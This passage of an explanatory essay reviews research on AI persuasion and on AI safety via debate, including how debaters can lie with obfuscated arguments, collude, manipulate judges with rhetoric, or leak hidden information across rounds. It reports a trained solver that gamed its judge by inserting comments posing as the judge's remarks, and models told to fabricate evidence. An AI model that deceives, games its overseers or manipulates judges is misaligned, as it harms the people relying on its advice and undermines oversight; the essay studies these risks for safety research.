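Quiz takers' accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude defended the correct answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it defended the wrong one. Claude corrected about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions in the first case and turned about 15 right answers wrong per 100 in the second. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude was defending, a quiz taker whom it talked out of her own answer had only a 45 per cent chance of ending up right. Her change of mind was still some evidence for Claude's answer, which would otherwise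 have had only a 30 per cent chance of being correct, but that evidence was too weak to justify the change. Human persuaders changed about 8 answers per 100 in each direction, so the people they won over had an even chance of being right. A real adviser would presumably defend the wrong answer less than half the time, so people who gave way to it would be right more often.

### What the listener already knows

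Claude's success rate fell by about 1.6 points with each question when it defended the wrong answer, but did not fall significantly when it defended the right one. DeepSeek v3 showed the same pattern. The advantage of defending the right answer therefore grew as the quiz went on, but the quiz takers could often recognise a wrong answer for themselves.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people are much less able to judge for themselves. The 30 questions covered science, logic and probability, and each had two possible answers. Students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, participants answered all the questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the AI was always right, always wrong or right half the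 time, depending on the group.

Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to trust the reliable AI more than the unreliable one, following it 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Participants who got no feedback did not learn to tell them apart. The AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the one that had always been right 38 per cent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. True claims were easier to argue for only when participants had been very confident of their original answers. The first of the four experiments had only 123 participants, so it could have missed a small truth advantage among less confident people.

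This helps explain why truth seemed to help in the quiz but not, on average, in the conversations about conspiracy theories. Listeners resist a false answer by drawing on what they already know about the question, so those who are unsure are less able to resist. Costello and colleagues chose participants who were unsure. Unfortunately, the hospital board most needs an adviser on questions its members know little about, where they are least able to resist a false answer.

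A good record can make the problem worse. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had received correct advice four times in a row before the AI argued for a false answer in the fifth discussion. It persuaded them about as strongly as it did the group as a whole. They had good reason to trust the AI and could not tell from the conversation that it was wrong this time.

### Whether listeners notice false claims

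In the experiments summarised in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some AI models made a larger share of accurate claims than the human persuaders did, and others a much smaller share. After each conversation, listeners rated how far they felt their partner had lied or made things up. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard more accurate ones.

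Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was better than the number of accurate claims did. These experiments did not randomly assign accuracy, so the figures cannot rule out a small advantage for true claims, but they do show that listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

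If listeners do not penalise false claims, a method can make an AI more persuasive while making it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average across the study was about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

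The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to provide facts. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also had no link to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model producing as many claims as possible runs out of accurate information.

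However, a more persuasive AI need not be less accurate. Among models that the researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Developers could therefore try to improve both, but if listeners are equally convinced by accurate and inaccurate claims, pressure to be accurate has to come from something other than the goal of persuading them.

### Instructing the AI to tell the truth

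In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, 6 per cent of its claims were false, down from 23 per cent in the second experiment, and belief in the theory rose by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 before. When it argued against the theory, belief still fell by 11 points, so the instruction had created a clear advantage for the true side.

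Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's. Among only the conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, promoting the theory moved people about 3 points less than debunking it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This experiment was not preregistered separately, so its results need repeating.

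True statements were enough to mislead many people. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and 5 in the third. The AI could imply something false by picking suggestive facts, leaving out their context or placing them side by side. An adviser could similarly mislead the hospital board by showing it only the trials that favour waiting, and a board member who checked every sentence would find no error. Fact-checking individual claims therefore gives only limited protection against a misleading case.

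GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved much like the truth-constrained GPT-4o, even though it had not been instructed to stick to the truth. When told to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21 per cent of conversations, argued against it in 63 per cent and refused outright in most of the rest. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points, although the model had been instructed to raise it. Only 4 per cent of its claims were false. Since it was allowed to invent evidence, this behaviour must have come from how OpenAI had built it.

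These safeguards work only when the model knows which claims are false. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had presumably learned that aeroplane trails are not a means of controlling people. An adviser that was mistaken about sepsis would still argue for its mistaken view if it were instructed to be truthful. The board also cannot tell from the conversation whether the adviser has such an instruction.

### Corrections and public statements

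False beliefs that an AI had induced were easy to reverse, and the corrections did not undo true beliefs. In the first experiment, some participants heard an AI argue for a theory. The researchers later told them that the AI might have deceived them, and a second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard the case against a theory also had a correcting conversation, and their belief in the theory stayed low.

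This is encouraging for anyone who can get an honest second opinion. But the correcting AI had the whole transcript, including the first AI's instructions, and had been told to look for falsehoods. Participants had also just read a warning from the researchers. A board that suspects its adviser would have none of these advantages, and would first have to work out which of two AIs to trust. The experiments also don't show whether a second AI could use deception to undo a successful debunking.

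People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with either Claude or Grok, and neither change was quite statistically significant. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for the theory did, even though the changes in private belief were similar.

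The researchers suggest that people take more care when sharing something that might be false, because being wrong in public can damage their reputation. If so, asking board members to put their names to a decision could restore some of the advantage that true claims lack in private conversation. It might help less with a sepsis policy, because neither answer is embarrassing to defend.

Costello and colleagues describe AI persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side", but they see the large changes, the corrections and the truth constraint as good news. The truth-blindness matters more for a human–AI dispute. The corrections and the constraint worked because researchers who already knew the facts controlled the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also concludes that if audiences cannot screen out inaccurate claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who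 build and deploy the AI. The large changes are the main sign that listeners themselves responded more to truth in private, and they occurred in a minority of conversations.

### How far the results extend

Fact-checking rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false and 2 per cent as true. The experiments are therefore a fair test of whether an AI can promote falsehoods, but the true side was nearly always the officially accepted one. A participant who dropped a theory completely may have been responding to strong evidence or returning to what most people around her believed. Testing true claims that most people reject would separate the two explanations. The hospital board's question is a third kind of case, because respectable experts could defend either policy.

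The persuaders were also far from being able to win every argument, and the likelihood ratio of 2.3 would have to fall if they became persuasive enough. The AI cannot win more than 100 per cent of the time when it is right, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its win rate when it is wrong. If an AI achieves large changes in 7 per cent of conversations when it is wrong, the ratio could in principle be as high as 14. The limit is 2 at 50 per cent and about 1.05 at 95 per cent. None of the models came near either of those rates, but the three that followed instructions in the fourth experiment raised belief in the theories by about 20 points on average, compared with 12 to 14 for GPT-4o.

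## The honesty assumptions behind AI debate

Listeners who hear only one persuader often cannot tell whether it is arguing for a true claim or a false one. They might do better if an equally able persuader argued the other side and pointed out what the listeners had missed. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle, hoping that people could then supervise an AI on questions too hard for them to answer themselves.

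### How the game works

The simplest version of debate has five steps.

1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training adjusts both AIs to win more often.

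Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, users can take the answer from step 2 without running a debate. Alice and Bob usually defend opposite answers, and experimenters often assign the sides. In the original proposal, though, they choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", meaning that the truthful side has an advantage when both sides are equally skilled and each can attack the other's case. If the claim holds, an AI that gives a false answer should expect to lose, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that may be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

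"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge would have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. The debate should therefore end when one of the AIs no longer expects to change the judge's mind, however certain the judge already feels. The hospital board stopped when its own members had no more objections, which is a much weaker test than stopping when an equally able AI has none.

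A debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice proposes Alaska for a vacation, her opponent counters with Bali, and she then switches to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali defeated Alaska. This rule keeps debates short because they follow a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant. The judge can still learn something about the arguments left out, since a strong opponent will have attacked the weakest point it could find.

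### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A debate can reduce a question that the judge could never answer to one that takes a few seconds to check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Asked how many are in each half of the range, she answers 95 in the lower half and 74 in the upper. The judge confirms that these add up to 169. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to the upper one. Alice splits that half, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, 767, which Alice has counted as prime. Bob says it equals 13 × 59, which the judge can check by multiplying.

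If Alice had given the true total, she could have answered truthfully in every round, and Bob would have had no false count to point to. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. The argument about sepsis might narrow similarly, from whether waiting is safe, to whether nurses can check stable patients every hour at night, to how many nurses are on the rota. According to *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the hope is that people will rely on an AI's answer only when a human has fully understood why it is correct, without deferring much to the AI.

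Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, gives this idea a more general form. Imagine a judge that is a computer program capable only of short calculations. On its own, it can answer only easy questions. If an AI shows it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. If a second AI may object, it can settle whether the first has a proposal that survives every objection. More rounds of point and counterpoint extend its reach further. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and a moderate number of rounds, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Moderate" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.)

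Irving and colleagues offer their complexity-theory proof only as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is a program that performs its check without error, whatever the debaters say. Persuasion plays no part in the proof, so it doesn't show whether debate would still work if a debater were superhumanly persuasive.

The debate about primes works because Alice and Bob are equally able, neither helps the other, Bob can always find the false count, and nobody can persuade the judge that 13 × 59 is not 767. Debates about real questions depend on the same four conditions, and superhuman persuasiveness affects each differently.

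### Equal strength

If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot refute. Using the same model for both should make them equally able, although speaking first or last could still give one of them an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest measuring this advantage and, if necessary, running each debate once in each order or having both AIs speak at the same time.

When the debaters are evenly matched, much of their persuasive power cancels out. Suppose the odds of a debater winning equal its skill divided by its opponent's, and arguing for the truth doubles those odds. The honest side then wins 67 per cent of debates between equals, and this stays the same if both sides become ten times as skilled. If only the liar becomes ten times as skilled, the honest side wins 17 per cent of the time.

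The calculation assumes that arguing for the truth keeps doubling the odds however skilled the debaters become, but it might not. If Alice and Bob could each make the judge believe anything, whoever spoke last would win, whether or not they were right. The verdict would be worthless even though the debaters were perfectly matched. Equal skill helps the judge when the debaters use it to find evidence and expose mistakes in each other's case, but not when they use it to sway her directly, since each would only undo the other's effect on her.

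This failure should sometimes be visible. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes her mind at the end of the debate, the method isn't working. A stable opinion is less conclusive, since one debater may have influenced the judge so strongly that the other cannot change her mind.

### Opposed interests

Rewarding both AIs when both are honest would require a definition of honesty that the trainers could apply without already knowing the truth. Nobody has one, so Alice and Bob could earn the reward by telling consistent lies. Irving and colleagues therefore make one side's gain the other's loss. Even then, two copies of one model might share an aim outside the game and cooperate on the few questions that affect it. If they are superhumanly persuasive, the judge is unlikely to notice their cooperation without help,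 and the only other participants who could warn her are the debaters themselves.

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* whether competition between parties who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the decision maker can verify what the parties report. If she is well informed and suitably sceptical, she may not need competition, as with a buyer who assumes the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough, but it can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

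This result is encouraging for the hospital board, because a second adviser with the opposite aim could make up for the board's inexperience at noticing omissions. But the advisers' interests have to conflict on whatever one of them might hide. If both came from a company that sells monitoring equipment, they could disagree about antibiotics and both keep quiet about a cheaper way of watching patients. Competition also helps only with information that the board can verify. Debate is supposed to do more, by turning a claim the judge can't check into one she can.

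### When nobody can find the error

A misleading claim is often shorter than its refutation. "Patients who waited for their results survived more often" may be true even if waiting is dangerous, because patients who died before their results came back weren't counted as having waited. An opponent needs more words to explain this problem, and the judge has to be able to follow the explanation. An AI trained to win would learn to use such claims if judges often lost patience with the reply.

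In that case Bob at least knows what is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a harder problem in *Debate update*. They had found it while testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

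Suppose Alice, one of the two AI debaters, gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Checking 20 steps at random will find the false one only 2 per cent of the time. If Bob, the other debater, can't locate it, his best honest reply is that there must be a mistake somewhere, although any particular step is probably fine. But a dishonest Bob could say exactly the same about a long argument that was correct. In both cases the judge would see a complicated argument that one AI vouches for and the other insists is mistaken, and she would have little basis for telling the cases apart.

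Barnes and Christiano explain how to build such an argument. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. The sub-claim must support his answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. He then defends it in the same way, and continues until he happens to be defending something true or has made enough false claims to support almost anything. He does not need to know which claims are false.

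The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography that mathematicians know to be the product of smaller ones, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater can deny that it has smaller factors by picking a number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, because it is so clearly unlike the honest one. They found no such clear difference in the arguments about physics.

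An obfuscated argument would defeat even a judge who was immune to flattery and pressure, because it does not rely on manipulation. Giving both debaters the same skill does not help if neither can find the error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power, which is a far smaller class than PSPACE.

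The problem is less serious for arguments that still hold when some steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps would have to be false before the conclusion failed, 20 random checks would expose a false conclusion 88 per cent of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. A consultant may rightly be 90 per cent sure about a patient because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check. Even when an honest argument existed for a physics question, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in its individual steps to favour the honest side, so a persuader who could lower that confidence by a few points would win.

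### Protocols that resist obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. The paper proves that an honest debater can always win using little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

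They extend this to questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out as clearly flawed. She must predict what share of people would agree that it is flawed, say three in four. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction. The guarantee is weaker here. The honest side wins at least three times in five, though repeating the debate raises its chances. The debate requires more human judgements if small changes in people's answers could alter the conclusion.

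The protocol works only if Alice can write out the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately. The proof allows for raters whose judgements vary at random, but the 2023 paper leaves open what happens if raters are wrong about particular questions. A superhuman persuader would exploit that gap, because a rater whom Alice can talk into agreeing with her is wrong about exactly the questions she chooses.

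*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If she has hidden an error where neither of them can find it, Bob can give many parts a low probability, and she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is unreasonable. Because Bob wins when nobody can find a flaw, obfuscation no longer helps Alice.

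They prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing. An honest prover can win too, but only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The judge will therefore reject some correct arguments that are unstable. When supervising a dangerous AI, this is better than accepting false arguments. It may not be better for the hospital board, since rejecting a sound but unstable case for waiting also affects patients. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

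*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question. Alice again breaks up her claim. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part to examine further. Suppose the board agrees to wait if most of 99 trials support waiting, and Alice says that 66 do. If fewer than half of the 99 really do, at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob then has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and ten such checks would expose her about 95 per cent of the time. If she claimed only 50 of the 99, a single false entry could change the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol doesn't allow so narrow a margin.

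When each trial needs an argument of its own, the chances of catching a lie at each layer multiply. With three layers like this one, Bob would catch a lie in about one debate in 64, so the judge would need about 190 debates to be 95 per cent sure of exposing it. That is still far fewer than the number of parts at the bottom of the full argument, which would be almost a million. This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than the 2025 one, because honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does, instead of only on average.

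Like all earlier theoretical work on debate, the protocol by Li and colleagues treats human judgement as a black box, which debaters can question without knowing anything about how it works. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can succeed on the same problems with substantially less work, so further progress requires assumptions about how people judge. The black box is also a worrying simplification for superhuman persuasion, because it leaves out how often people's answers depend on who is asking and what the asker said beforehand.

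### Persuading the judge directly

In 2002, Yudkowsky warned that an advanced AI could take over a human mind through text alone. This warning applies to any format in which the judge reads what the AIs write. Irving and colleagues accept that a strong AI with harmful aims might be able to do this, but they think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so the rules should keep statements short. An AI would then need many statements to manipulate the judge, and its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. A judge is also harder to manipulate when they only have to check a simple fact, such as 13 × 59 = 767.

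Some of the evidence supports this reply. The gatekeepers who released Yudkowsky had agreed to talk to him for at least two hours. In the experiments with expert persuaders, an AI limited to short, slow replies lost its lead over the coached debaters. But the opponent's warning has to come before the manipulation succeeds, and the judge has to believe it. A sufficiently persuasive AI could tell her in advance to expect a false accusation.

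The last step may also be harder to check than a multiplication. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob defends the lemma by citing a theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one logical inference, but the judge doesn't know half the words in it. She might still be able to check its logic, or she might accept an inference that only looks valid. Irving and colleagues also worry about judges who believe what they want to hear, and suggest using several judges, choosing better ones or training them.

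Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway people who judge a debate. They generated debates about detective stories, with one AI accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side repeated its key information early, wrote at greater length, used logical fallacies or used needless jargon. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, and earned a small bonus for being right. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. None of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself.

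A shift of that size would lower a judge's accuracy from 70 per cent to about 61 per cent if only the lying side used the tricks. However, the researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the average trick is probably less effective. They also left the other side's statements unchanged, so it never responded to the manipulation. An opponent that pointed out a fallacy might have cancelled its effect. The experiment shows that the debate format does not make people immune to rhetoric, but it did not test the defence that Irving and colleagues rely on.

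A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for another purpose. An adviser that is right about sepsis could illustrate its case with examples that all make one supplier look unreliable. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shades each of its estimates too slightly for the judge's check to catch. The information these estimates convey about an unrelated question can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so keeping statements short protects the judge less when there are many of them. The paper proposes looking for small deviations that persist across rounds, which makes this particular strategy harder but gives the judge more work. The model measures how much information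 the exchange conveys, but it does not show whether a person would notice or believe it.

### When the human is a party

The hospital board has neither of the protections that debate is supposed to provide, because its opponent is far more skilled than it is and no third party decides the result. The board has to find the errors in the adviser's case on its own and also judge whether it has found them.

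The board could ask a second AI to argue for the one-hour rule, and limit itself to judging. How much this helps depends on how good the second AI is. The table uses the same invented rule as before, that being right doubles a side's odds of winning, and assumes the board starts at 50 per cent.

| Who opposes the adviser | Adviser wins when right | Adviser wins when wrong | Belief in the adviser's claim after it wins |
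|---|---|---|---|
| An AI as skilled as the adviser | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| An AI half as skilled | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| The board alone, a tenth as skilled | 95% | 83% | 53% |

If the adviser argues against an equally skilled advocate, its win is about as informative as a win by the ordinary consultant. A weaker advocate still restores much of the lost information, as long as it is really trying to win. Skill here includes access to the same trials, patient records and computing time, because an advocate that had only what the adviser chose to share could lose a case it ought to win.

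The board could get an equal match for the adviser by using a copy of it, but the copy would probably have the same blind spots. A model from another developer is less likely to share them or to collude with the adviser, but it may also be less capable.

The advocate must be honest as well as able. In debate training, competition is supposed to produce honesty because an AI that lies loses more often. An advocate that the board brings in for one meeting may never have had such training. If it invents evidence for the one-hour rule and the adviser fails to notice, the board ends up with the wrong policy because of that false evidence. The advocate should also be free to concede. Debaters in the original proposal could agree with each other, and an honest advocate that examined the trials and conceded would tell the board more than one told to defend the one-hour rule whatever it found.

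Debate could also help if the adviser's developer had used it successfully in training, because the adviser would then tend to give honest answers even when nobody was arguing against it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the case for this requires accurate verdicts, and also training that settles on a stable strategy, explores enough alternatives on the way, and isn't defeated by obfuscated arguments. If all of that held, the board would have good reason to trust the adviser's recommendation as testimony, but that reason would come from evidence about the adviser's training, not from its argument with the board.

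## Experiments with debating AIs and weaker judges

To find out whether debate favours the truth, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge cannot. They usually create these by hiding a text from the judge. For example, two debaters read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debate, then picks an answer. The researchers know which answer is correct, so they can count how often the judge picks it and compare that with the 50% expected from guessing.

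They compare this accuracy with that of judges who get no help and that of judges in consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The consultant defends the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest, and the judge doesn't know which.

Consultancy is the experimental setup closest to a person disputing with one AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The hospital board is in that position too, except that it starts with its own view and its adviser is presumably right more than half the time.

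The results of a consultancy experiment also show how far the four-step argument applies. The consultant is right in half the sessions, so if it won every session, the judge would be right half the time. A judge accuracy of 50 per cent therefore means that the consultant's wins are no evidence that it is right. An accuracy of 60 per cent means that the consultant wins 20 percentage points more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

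### Debates about a hidden story

In the earliest trials, held in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY collection. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates lasted one or two turns and did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues introduced the hidden-text version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that judges made many of their mistakes in the human consultancies because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

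AI debaters succeeded a year later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used science-fiction stories several thousand words long and chose questions that careful readers had all answered correctly. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with a transcript of at most 900 words. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those.

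| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges did nearly as well under debate as people who could read the stories, who got at least 89 per cent right. The consultant persuaded the AI judge only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so its success was very weak evidence that it was right.

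Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every case that human judges got wrong. In debates, judges usually erred because the honest side had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, they usually erred because they had failed to get the consultant to produce the passages that counted against the consultant's answer. A consultant defending a wrong answer has no reason to volunteer those passages, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, probably because the debaters were already asking each other better questions.

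These results depend heavily on the checked quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, AI judges became less accurate under both debate and consultancy, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguing itself helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

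The hospital board could check a quotation from a trial report in the same way, but not something an AI has absorbed from millions of documents and cannot trace to any of them. A single story also contains everything relevant to the question, which no single trial does.

### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, mainly by choosing among drafts. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model, which like the judge had not read the story, picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge. In some cases, a model criticised the draft and the debater rewrote it.

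The researchers built 20 debaters this way from four language models, had them argue against each other, and gave them Elo ratings like those used in chess. A debater rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten times as often as it loses. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones, so the difference between the two measures the truth advantage.

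Debaters generally did better when they defended the right answer, especially the more persuasive ones. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate when the debater was rated higher. But under consultancy, the judge was less accurate with consultants that won more often, because selection improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending the truth and poor at defending falsehoods, so they had more room to improve at the latter.

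Part of this contrast is arithmetic. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so one that always won would leave the judge right only half the time, whereas in a debate between copies of the same model one side always loses. That alone doesn't make accuracy rise. Accuracy rose because the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew with skill among these 20 debaters, and it might not keep growing with more skilled ones.

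There are reasons to doubt that it would. The debater's rating depended most on which language model it used, and better debaters quoted more of the story accurately, so "more persuasive" here largely meant better at finding evidence. An AI that became more persuasive by learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses could have the opposite effect. Choosing among more than 16 versions also gave GPT-4-Turbo no further benefit, so the experiment covers a narrow range of skill, well below that of the systems that out-persuaded elite debaters in 2025 and 2026.

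Kenton and colleagues used training, which puts much more pressure on a model than selection does. They rewarded a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training. In one setup, the solver faced the judge alone, as a consultant does. In the debate setup, the same model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

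Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments that posed as the judge's remarks. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3 per cent.

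In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Their word limit prevented this growth in length, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions.

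One variation supports the idea that truth has an advantage. The researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training undid the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. A less encouraging variation rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions itself, but convincing a weaker judge was a separate skill, and it improved at that only slowly.

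### When the gap in ability widens

A judge who cannot see the story lacks information, but she might be as intelligent as the debaters. If she could read the story, she would not need a debate. A board facing a superhuman adviser, however, might read every trial the adviser has read and still not follow the reasoning.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had stronger models debate before weaker ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did better than consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues add that in the 2024 results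 debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge.

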